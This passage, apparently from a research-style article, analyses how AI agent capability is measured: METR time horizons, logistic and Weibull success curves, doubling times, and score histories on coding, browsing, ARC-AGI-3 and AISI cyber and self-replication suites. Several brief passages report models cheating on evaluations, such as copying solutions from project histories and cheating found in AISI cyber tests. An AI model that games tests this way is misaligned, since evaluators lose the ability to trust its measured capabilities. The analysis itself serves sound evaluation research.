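On both curves, the rise from 40% to 80% takes more horizon growth than the rise from 10% to 20%. The rise from 40% to 80% takes 4.4 doublings on one curve and 2.0 on the other, a difference of about 17 months at seven months per doubling. The next table shows where an agent ends up after a single step on each scale.

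| Starting success rate | Success rate doubles | Failure rate halves | Odds double | Horizon doubles (logistic, *β* = 0.405) | Horizon doubles (constant failure rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 55% | 18% | 14% | 32% |
| 40% | 80% | 70% | 57% | 50% | 63% |
| 80% | Impossible | 90% | 89% | 86% | 89% |

In Ord's model, doubling the horizon of an agent that almost always succeeds halves its failure rate. On the logistic curve for Opus 4.5, the same doubling cuts the failure rate by only a third.

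### Which curve fits METR's data better

The two curves can share a 50% horizon and still give very different success rates for much shorter or longer tasks. With a horizon of 289 minutes, they give these values:

| Human time of the task | Logistic curve for Opus 4.5 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% | 99.8% |
| 10 minutes | 88% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
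| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 0.3% |

Ord drew his curve over METR's charts for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as the logistic curve overall, better for some agents and worse for others. He considered his curve the better starting assumption because it has one adjustable parameter per agent instead of two. He did not formally test how well the curves fitted, but he called for someone to do so.

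Ord's model implies that every agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this was close enough given the noise. For Opus 4.5, the model implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, whereas METR's estimate is 27. That gap is large, but it isn't a clean test of the model because the 27 minutes come from the logistic curve.

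Hamilton (2026), in a blog post, supplied a better test with the Weibull curve, a standard extension of Ord's model:

*p* = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*κ*)

Here *s* sets the length scale and *κ* determines how the failure rate per minute of human time changes with task length. If *κ* is 1, the rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If *κ* is below 1, the rate falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people.

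Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate, because every model's *κ* was significantly below 1. His original curve overestimates success on tasks shorter than the 50% horizon and underestimates it on longer ones.

The logistic and Weibull curves are much harder to tell apart. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve fitted seven language models better than the other did, and the logistic curve did slightly better overall. METR ran a broader comparison in March 2026. For each agent, it left out one family of tasks, fitted a curve to the rest, and checked how well the curve predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with one slope for all agents predicted best. METR's usual logistic curve, which has a separate slope for each agent, did slightly worse, performing about as well as the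 Weibull curve. METR didn't test Ord's original curve, so the case against that curve still comes mainly from Hamilton's estimates of *κ*.

Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that a shared slope predicts better than separate slopes, on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. A shared slope also simplifies the meaning of a doubling, because each doubling of the horizon then multiplies the odds of success by the same factor for every agent, and the 50% and 80% horizons always grow in proportion.

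### Does an agent become more reliable as it works?

Hamilton and Ord read a *κ* below 1 as a sign that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, perhaps because they correct their mistakes. The curve alone can't show this, since some tasks are harder than others of the same length.

Suppose that the failure rate is constant within each task, but half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent would complete about 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks, and nearly all the ten-hour tasks it completed would be easy ones. If every task had the same constant failure rate, 72% success at one hour would imply only 4% at ten hours. Someone who saw only the averages would therefore conclude that the failure rate falls with time.

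Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any logistic curve whose 50% horizon is at least four times its 80% horizon could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate. The curve for Opus 4.5 meets this condition, with a ratio of 10.7. Ord could therefore be right that each task has a constant failure rate even if his curve is wrong for the whole suite.

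Repeated attempts at the same task can test whether the failure rate stays constant during a task. If it does, two attempts at a task are as likely to both succeed as one attempt at a task twice as long. The task length at which both attempts succeed half the time should then be half the ordinary 50% horizon. If the failure rate falls during a task, that length should be less than half the horizon.

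Zhao applied this reasoning to METR's published attempts and found no evidence of a falling rate. For the five best models on METR's first suite, the results suggested a rising rate, but that finding disappeared on the newer suite when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The method also relies on assumptions the data can't confirm, including that task difficulty is spread in the same way at every length. AI assistants did much of the mathematical work, which Zhao says he checked, and the result needs independent confirmation. For now, the logistic curve reasonably summarizes how success varies with task length, but it isn't evidence about what happens during an attempt.

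### What the curves assume about human time

In Ord's model, human time adds up, so one 60-minute task is as hard as six 10-minute tasks that all have to succeed. In the logistic curve, each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount, whether the task grows from 2 minutes to 4 or from 8 hours to 16. Both assume that longer tasks are harder for agents because they take people longer.

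Tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for agents. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in models' success rates. But some tasks that are quick for people, such as simple spatial puzzles, are hard for agents, and some that are slow for people, such as routine calculation, are easy for agents. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than one 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could share the work.

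According to Nguyen and Fithian, a doubling of human time adds more difficulty at some task lengths than at others. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, fitted to the results of 26 AI models. Difficulty for the models hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Growth in a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The curve also predicted held-out results better than the straight line did.

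The way METR times people may explain part of that flat stretch. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which has little to do with how hard the task is.

Human time also depends on who is being timed. When METR gave contractors several issues from its own software project, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. One issue took a contractor 81 minutes and a maintainer 5 minutes. The agents' success rates were closer to what the contractors' times would predict, so METR describes its human times as those of a capable newcomer, such as a new employee or a freelancer.

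Errors in human times that vary with task length are more serious than a constant factor, because they stretch one part of the scale. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore likely to include many overestimates. For the best agents, METR's rough correction lowers the 50% horizon by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. The same correction raises 80% horizons by about 20%, because random errors in the human times make the curve shallower.

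### Why METR doesn't report 99% horizons

For many jobs, a success rate of 50% or even 80% is too low to be useful. The formulas can give a horizon for any success rate, but at 99% the answer depends mostly on which formula the researcher chose. For Opus 4.5, Ord's original model gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while METR's logistic curve gives about 7 seconds. The better-fitting curves also differ, and Ord reports that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic curve's. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible, but says the data don't show which is right.

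Measuring the 99% horizon directly would require a large set of tasks at the length where agents fail one time in a hundred. If that length is a few seconds, the tasks are hard to design, and small delays distort measurements of how long humans take. And if 1% of the tasks have tests that reject correct work, even a perfect agent scores 99%. Hamilton estimates that telling the logistic and Weibull curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks.

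METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at about the same pace as those at 50% and 80%. Even if they do, the delay between reliability levels is uncertain. If horizons double every seven months, Ord's original model implies that agents reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after they reach 50%, while the logistic curve for Opus 4.5 implies a delay of more than six and a half years.

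## How fast success rates have risen on fixed sets of tasks

The per-attempt success rate has more than doubled from one model release to the next on some suites, risen by a few percent on others, and sometimes fallen.

The table below collects score histories for eight suites. The SWE-bench paper reported the 1.96% for Anthropic's Claude 2, and OpenAI published GPT-4o's score when it introduced SWE-bench Verified. The 2026 score on that suite and the BrowseComp scores come from Steel, which collects published results, many of them reported by the models' developers. BrowseComp is a suite of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the network attack called The Last Ones and the tests of self-replication skills, which an AI model would need to copy itself onto other computers. The scores on CyScenarioBench, a set of offensive cybersecurity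 tasks, come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Suite | Date | Model | Score | Months since last row | Success rate multiplied by | Odds multiplied by | Known changes besides the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Oct 2023 | Claude 2 | 1.96% | – | – | – | – |
| | Aug 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% | 10 | 16.9 | 25 | Tasks (Verified subset) and scaffold |
| | Jun 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 22 | 2.9 | 43 | Scaffold |
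| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | Start | Leading model | 23.3% | – | – | – | – |
| | Later | Leading model | 80.3% | 8 | 3.4 | 13 | – |
| Terminal-Bench | May 2025 to Mar 2026 | Average of six models | 65.7% | – | – | – | – |
| | Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 6 or more | 1.3 | 3.6 | Tasks (2.0 to 2.1), scaffold and submission rules |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard scaffold | Mar 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – | – | – | – |
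| | Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 4 | 60 | Not a probability | – |
| | Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1 | 2.1 | Not a probability | Developer |
| Self-replication skills | 2023 | Best model | 5% | – | – | – | – |
| | 2025 | Best model | 60% | About 24 | 12 | 28.5 | – |
| The Last Ones | Sep 2025 to Mar 2026 | Six earlier models | 0 of 40 | – | – | – | – |
| | Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 1 | Undefined | Undefined | – |
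| | May 2026 | Newer version of the same model | 6 of 10 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.5 | – |
| BrowseComp | Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 54.9% | – | – | – | – |
| | Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 65.8% | 4 | 1.20 | 1.6 | – |
| | Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 82.7% | 3 | 1.26 | 2.5 | – |
| | Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | 1 | 1.02 | 1.1 | – |
| | Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | About 2 | 1.07 | 1.7 | – |
| CyScenarioBench | Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | – | – | – | – |
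| | Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 59% | About 3 | 2.2 | 3.9 | – |

### From one release to the next

Most rows in the table skip several releases or switch developers. BrowseComp and CyScenarioBench come closest to following one developer's line of models. OpenAI's score on BrowseComp never rose by more than 26% in a step, while its score on CyScenarioBench more than doubled in one. The BrowseComp score started at 54.9%, so it could not have doubled.

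The size of a step also depends on what counts as a generation. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and Steel lists its BrowseComp score as 77.3%. Including this model splits the largest BrowseComp step, a factor of 1.26, into factors of 1.17 and 1.07. Anthropic's BrowseComp score fell from 83.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 79.3% with Opus 4.7, then rose to 84.3% with Opus 4.8. The developers chose their own tools and reasoning settings, so small changes in score may not come from the models.

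A low starting score leaves room for a doubling but doesn't guarantee one. On *OSWorld 2.0*, Opus 4.7 fully completed 18.2% of tasks, and Opus 4.8's rate was only 1.13 times as high. Irregular also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a suite of attacks on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the challenges labelled easy, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63%, 30% and 39%. Although GPT-5.6 Sol's three rates were nearly equal, GPT-6 Astra's were 4.5, 2.0 and 2.3 times as high. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, elite.

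The scores developers report depend on the scaffold and budget as well as the model. McFadyen and colleagues held both fixed while testing three releases from each of two developers: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. With one long attempt per task, the six models completed an average of 65.7% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 67.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks.

Those averages are too high for the success rate to have doubled with every release. If each model had at least doubled its predecessor's rate, the newest of the three could have scored at most 100%, the middle one 50% and the oldest 25%, for an average of at most 58.3%. This reasoning holds only under the study's generous scoring rule, which counts an attempt as a success if any of its submissions is correct. If only first submissions counted, the averages would be about 10 points lower on Terminal-Bench and 14 points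 lower on SWE-bench Pro, too low to rule out doubling.

McFadyen and colleagues also counted how many tasks each model could solve in at least two of five attempts. This number grew from one model generation to the next on all six suites they analyzed, with the smallest growth on SWE-bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, FrontierMath and the cybersecurity tasks, the growth came mostly from harder tasks.

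### SWE-bench from 2% to 95%

SWE-bench has the longest history in the table, but its first step, from Claude 2 to GPT-4o, is the hardest to interpret because the two models had different setups. Claude 2 scored 1.96% without running as an agent. It received the issue and some files chosen by a search program, and wrote its fix in a single response. GPT-4o used a scaffold called Agentless, which led it through finding the fault, writing a fix and checking it.

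Part of the rise from 1.96% to 33.2% came from a change in the tasks. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on the Verified subset. Switching to the subset therefore accounts for about one of the roughly four doublings.

Scaffolds continued to affect success rates after that. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared the best model in a basic scaffold with the best combination of model and scaffold built for SWE-bench. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, new models in the basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent.

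The final percentage points of the rise are weak evidence that agents became better programmers. OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in about 82 of the 500 Verified tasks. An agent that scores 95.5% fails only 22 or 23 tasks, so it must pass at least 59 of the flawed ones, perhaps from memory.

OpenAI reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is 1.8 doublings, or one every four and a half months, although faulty tests affect roughly 30% of the tasks. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a series of scores that is easier to interpret because the center runs models from different developers through one evaluation framework. The center checked its set-up by reproducing the results OpenAI had published for GPT-5.4.

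### What an ARC-AGI-3 score counts

The largest ratio in the table is the 60-fold rise on ARC-AGI-3 between March and July 2026. It spans three releases in Anthropic's Opus line (4.7, 4.8 and 5), so it averages a factor of 3.9 per release. GPT-6 Astra then doubled the score in just over a month. (Its 99.9% came from a different scaffold, so it doesn't belong in this series.)

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions an agent takes to complete each level, so it isn't the share of tasks completed. For each completed level, the ARC Prize Foundation divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the agent took, then squares the result. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25% on that level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An agent that doesn't complete the level scores zero.

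An agent can therefore double its score by using 29% fewer actions, without completing any more levels. If an agent completed every level with the same efficiency, a score of 0.50% would mean that it took 14 times as many actions as a person, 30.16% would mean 1.8 times as many, and 62.7% would mean 1.3 times as many. Agents can also raise their scores by completing more levels, and the total score doesn't distinguish these gains from gains in efficiency. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is real progress, but it doesn't mean that the success rate rose from 1 in 200 to nearly 2 in 3.

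### Self-replication skills and other AISI tests

Success on AISI's self-replication evaluations rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. That is 3.6 doublings, or about one every seven months. This pace could not have continued, because the success rate would have passed 100% about five months later. The tasks are simplified, and AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

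Two other AISI series rose at a broadly similar pace. In late 2023, the best models completed less than 5% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. On apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, the average success rate rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. All three series went from low rates to near the middle of the scale, the range where a success rate has the most room to rise.

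The report's summary also states that "performance in some areas is doubling every eight months". The eight-month figure it goes on to give is for the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, not for the success rates described above.

### Did success on the simulated network attack double?

The Last Ones is a single task in which an agent starts with access to a simulated company network and has to take it over completely, which requires 32 steps in sequence. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a network of about 20 machines in four sections and estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours. The main tests allow 100 million tokens per attempt. Nobody defends the network, and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

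AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had finished it. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint, a version of a model saved later in its development. The success rate apparently doubled in a month without a new model generation.

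Ten attempts per test are too few to establish that an increase from 3 successes to 6 reflects a rise in the true success rate. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 and about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10, so the true rate could have been 45% both times.

If the two checkpoints were equally capable, randomly dividing the 9 successes between two sets of ten attempts would give a split at least as uneven as 6 and 3 about 37% of the time by Fisher's exact test, far above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint. AISI reports a cost of about $85 for a full-length attempt with Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, 40 attempts would cost about $3,400 per checkpoint, though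 Mythos Preview's price may differ.

The evidence for a rise from earlier models is stronger. Six earlier models made 40 attempts in total with the same token budget and none finished, while Mythos Preview finished in 3 of its 10 attempts. If all 50 attempts had had the same chance of success, all three successes would have been Mythos Preview's only 0.6% of the time. But some of the 40 attempts were by clearly weaker models. Compared with Opus 4.6 alone, which failed all ten of its attempts, Mythos Preview's result is inconclusive (*p* ≈ 0.21), though the newer checkpoint's 6 out of 10 is statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.01).

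Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in one of AISI's two simulated attacks, and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed 22. The earlier checkpoint never finished the other attack, Cooling Tower, but the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. So agents became better at these attacks during the spring of 2026, but how much they improved between April and May is unknown.

By August, four publicly released models had finished The Last Ones, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) The two best finished in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and the most capable US models completed 28.5 steps on average. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished in 1 of 10 attempts and averaged 17 steps.

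The average number of steps completed rose by a factor of 1.4 from Opus 4.6 to the first Mythos Preview checkpoint, and by a further factor of 1.3 from there to the leading models of the summer. Over the same period, the completion rate rose from zero to 60 or 70%. An agent has to complete every step to finish a task, so a moderate increase in the average number of steps completed can turn a task agents never finish into one they usually finish.

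These results cover only one network. According to its list of publications, AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so the successful attempts also need checking.

### Why the ratios shrink as scores rise

Suppose that every release multiplies the odds of success on a suite by four, starting from a success rate of 2%.

| Release | Success rate | Multiplied by |
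|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0% | – |
| 1 | 7.5% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 24.6% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 56.6% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 95.4% | 1.1 |

Progress in this example is perfectly steady on the odds scale, but the success rate nearly quadruples at first and then almost stops rising. Someone who started watching at the third release might conclude that the success rate roughly doubles with each generation, but the next release would not fit that pattern.

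The real suites follow the same broad pattern. The success rate on SWE-bench doubled every 2.5 months between 2023 and 2024, and every 14 months on average after that. The odds of success doubled every 2.2 months in the first period and every 4.1 months in the second. The slowdown is much milder when measured in odds, and the change of tasks and the move from a single answer to a scaffold can account for at least some of it.

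Ratios at low scores also depend on just a few successes, and the ratio is undefined when the starting rate is zero. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level cybersecurity tasks. A year later, AISI measured a success rate of 73% for Mythos Preview. This rise from zero has no doubling time, but it matters more than most of the doublings in the table.

Near the maximum, even a large cut in failures raises the success rate by only a small proportion, and faulty tests can cause many of the failures that remain. Even if agents improve at a steady pace, a doubling time fitted to the early scores will predict success rates above 100%, while one fitted to the late scores will make it look as if progress has almost stopped.

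Unlike success rates, odds have no upper limit, but they still rise unevenly. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the odds of success on BrowseComp rose by a factor of 1.1, while from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the odds on FrontierCyber's easy challenges rose by a factor of 10. Each benchmark tests particular skills, and a new model may improve greatly at some and hardly at all at others.

### When a suite fills up

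Once the best agents complete nearly every task in a suite, evaluators stop learning from it and replace it. SWE-bench Verified appeared in August 2024, and OpenAI advised developers to abandon it in February 2026. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but only for about five months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

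AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks are also close to saturation. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours, with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps the limit this low partly because success rates are otherwise too high to calculate how task length affects them. The limit also makes older and newer models comparable and keeps the suite useful for longer, but the results understate what the newest models can do. AISI is now building harder simulated networks with active defenders.

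The best scores usually drop when a new suite is released, as they did with *OSWorld 2.0*, and large ratios become possible again as scores climb from that lower start. Steel already lists 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol on *OSWorld 2.0*, three times Claude Opus 4.8's 20.6% rate of full completion. This is a tripling only if the 62.6% excludes partial credit, which was how GPT-5.5 had earned 49.5% on the same suite.

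To connect an old suite to a new one, researchers need models that have attempted both. Opus 4.8's odds of success are 5.1 on OSWorld-Verified and 0.26 on *OSWorld 2.0*, so by that measure the new suite is about 20 times as hard for it. UK AISI and CAISI generalize this comparison with item response theory to place models tested on several cybersecurity suites on one scale. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, and a gain of about 120 points doubles them. Researchers can keep using such a scale after a suite saturates if enough models and tasks overlap. Kimi K3's position on the AISI and CAISI scale is less certain than the other models' because it is based on a single suite of 41 tasks.

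## How fast the time horizon has doubled

A success rate can't keep doubling because it can't exceed 100%, so claims that AI agents keep doubling in capability rest mostly on the 50% time horizon. METR's estimates of the horizon's doubling time range from about three months to about seven, mostly because they cover different years. METR's January 2026 analysis gives 196 days for models released since 2019 and 89 days for models released since 2024.

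### Fitting a line to the horizons

METR works in two stages, as *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* explains. It estimates each model's horizon from a logistic curve, then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons by ordinary least squares:

log₂ *h* = *a* + *b* × *d*

Here *h* is the horizon, *d* is the model's release date in days, and *b* is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/*b* days. On this scale, a rise from 4 minutes to 8 minutes counts as much as a rise from 4 hours to 8 hours.

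Five models from the January 2026 table are enough to show the calculation:

| Model | Days after GPT-4's release | 50% horizon (minutes) | log₂ of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 713 | 60 | 5.91 |
| o3 | 764 | 121 | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | 877 | 214 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 986 | 320 | 8.32 |

The best-fit line through these points rises by 0.0066 doublings a day, or one doubling every 151 days. A fit to the four models other than GPT-4 gives 120 days. METR's own fit for models since 2023 uses more models and gives 131 days.

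The trend is meant to describe the best models available at each date. In METR's first data set, 17 of the 33 models were state of the art when they came out, as were 11 of the 14 that METR measured again in January 2026. METR left out some of the others because they were far from the frontier at release and would hardly have changed the trend. METR also doesn't measure every important release. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, for example, had no published horizon on its tracking page.

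METR calculates its margins of error by *bootstrapping*, which means repeating an analysis on many random variations of the data. For each variation, METR draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and fits everything again. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

Drawing whole families and tasks matters because repeated attempts at the same task add little information. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases. A curve like METR's would have predicted about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

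The resulting interval covers chance in which tasks were chosen and in how the attempts went. It doesn't cover errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact, or chance in which models came out. This last source of uncertainty matters for short periods, where one model can shift the trend line a lot.

### METR's estimates from March 2025 to January 2026

Kwa and colleagues published the original trend in March 2025, with a doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, the enlarged suite of 228 tasks, which has 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. Its table compares the two suites (95% confidence intervals in brackets where METR gives them):

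| Models released since | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the newer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The two figures for 2019 agree partly because they share data. METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the start of the trend line didn't change. It didn't run these models on the new suite because they would have needed a substantially different scaffold.

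The new suite gives faster growth from 2023 on. It lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those of GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. The new doubling time of 131 days is barely inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval also allows for the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, but the two suites share 155 tasks, 53 of them revised, so the change is more notable than its place inside the interval suggests.

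METR also changed the software it uses to run the attempts. On the first suite's tasks, the change lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270 minutes. Between those two models, the horizon doubled every 113 days with the old software and every 102 days with the new. Some of this difference is probably chance. When METR ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 on the new suite, each model's horizon was nearly the same with either software.

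### The correction of March 2026 and the limits of the suite

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its *regularization*, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. According to METR, the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. This matters for comparisons between individual models but barely changes the trend. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so if it applied in full to Claude Opus 4.5 and not at all to GPT-4, the average doubling time between them would rise from 151 to 159 days.

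The lack of long tasks is a larger problem, because in the months after the January release, models began to complete some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this was twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, after only two months. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

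The upper end of such an interval is so high because locating the curve requires failures as well as successes. If an agent completes most of the longest tasks, the data show that its horizon is long but provide little evidence of how long. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, although she works at METR.

One uncertain model at the end of a short series has a large effect on the slope. The table shows what happens when Opus 4.6 joins the four models from 2025 in the worked example:

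| Assumed horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling time across the five models |
|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (bottom of the interval) | 150 days |
| 12 hours (METR's estimate) | 109 days |
| 66 hours (top of the interval) | 70 days |

The four earlier horizons predate the March correction, but that makes little difference here. Even if METR made no mistakes, a doubling time based mainly on the newest models could be several weeks too long or too short.

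On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The 80% horizon is easier to measure because more tasks are near the relevant length. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as about 4 hours. In June METR (2026) found that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. After that, nobody could use the suite to tell whether the trend was continuing for frontier models.

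Some analysts filled the gap by converting other scores into time horizons. Naam describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organization 80,000 Hours, used a similar index from Anthropic to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. These estimates depend on the old relationship between the index and the horizon still holding for models whose horizons nobody has measured well, so they aren't evidence that it does.

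### The update of November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's next round of results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added tasks it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. METR also added more open-ended tasks, some of which depend on judgement. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially.

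The original paper reported that the time horizon doubled every seven months. Newsroom America says the original plot showed a doubling every four months, which is closer to METR's later estimate of 4.3 months for models since 2023 and to the slope that *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives for Time Horizon 1.1.

To measure the horizons of strong agents, METR needs tasks that they sometimes fail, and the longer tasks provide these again. But the human times of the added tasks are estimates. A month before the update, Nguyen and Fithian warned that there is no reason to expect longer tasks to continue the pattern of the existing ones, which go up to about 30 hours. For example, difficulty for agents might rise slowly from 30 to 100 hours of human time if the extra hours consist of routine work. Horizons would then grow quickly across that range without much improvement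 in the agents. A fit that assumes a straight line would hide this effect, so they recommend plotting the difficulty of the new tasks against their human times.

### How many doublings there are in a generation

The number of doublings between two models in the January 2026 table is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between their horizons. From Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, for example, the horizon rose from 101 to 320 minutes, a factor of 3.2, or 1.7 doublings.

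| Step | Days between releases | Doublings | Days per doubling | Doublings on the first suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 877 | 5.9 | 148 | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 | 186 | 1.7 | 112 | 1.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 | 87 | 0.75 | 116 | 0.6 |

The number of doublings per step varies by a factor of eight, but days per doubling vary by a factor of only 1.3, because steps with more doublings mostly took longer. Calendar time is therefore a much better unit than generations for measuring horizon growth.

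As on BrowseComp, the number of doublings per generation depends on which releases count as generations. If o3 counts as one, the 5.9 doublings from GPT-4 to GPT-5 split into 5.1 from GPT-4 to o3 and 0.8 from o3 to GPT-5.

The number of doublings between two models is also less certain than the trend. GPT-5 was 4.7 doublings above GPT-4 on the first suite, and changing the tasks added more than one doubling to that gap. The confidence intervals for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (32 to 106 minutes) and Opus 4 (58 to 170 minutes) overlap widely. The overlap overstates the doubt about which model is better, because both attempted the same tasks and an easy suite raises both horizons. Still, the difference between 0.75 and 0.6 doublings is too uncertain to mean much.

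If the time horizon doubles about every four months, a developer that releases a new model at that pace will see the horizon double with each generation. If the developer starts releasing a model every two months, each generation will bring about half a doubling, even though progress is no slower. A count of doublings per generation can describe the change between two named models, but a forecaster who uses it also needs to know when the next models will come out.

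A doubled time horizon does not mean a doubled success rate. With the slope for Opus 4.5, the 1.7 doublings from Opus 4 would roughly double the odds of success on a task of a given length, so the success rate would less than double.

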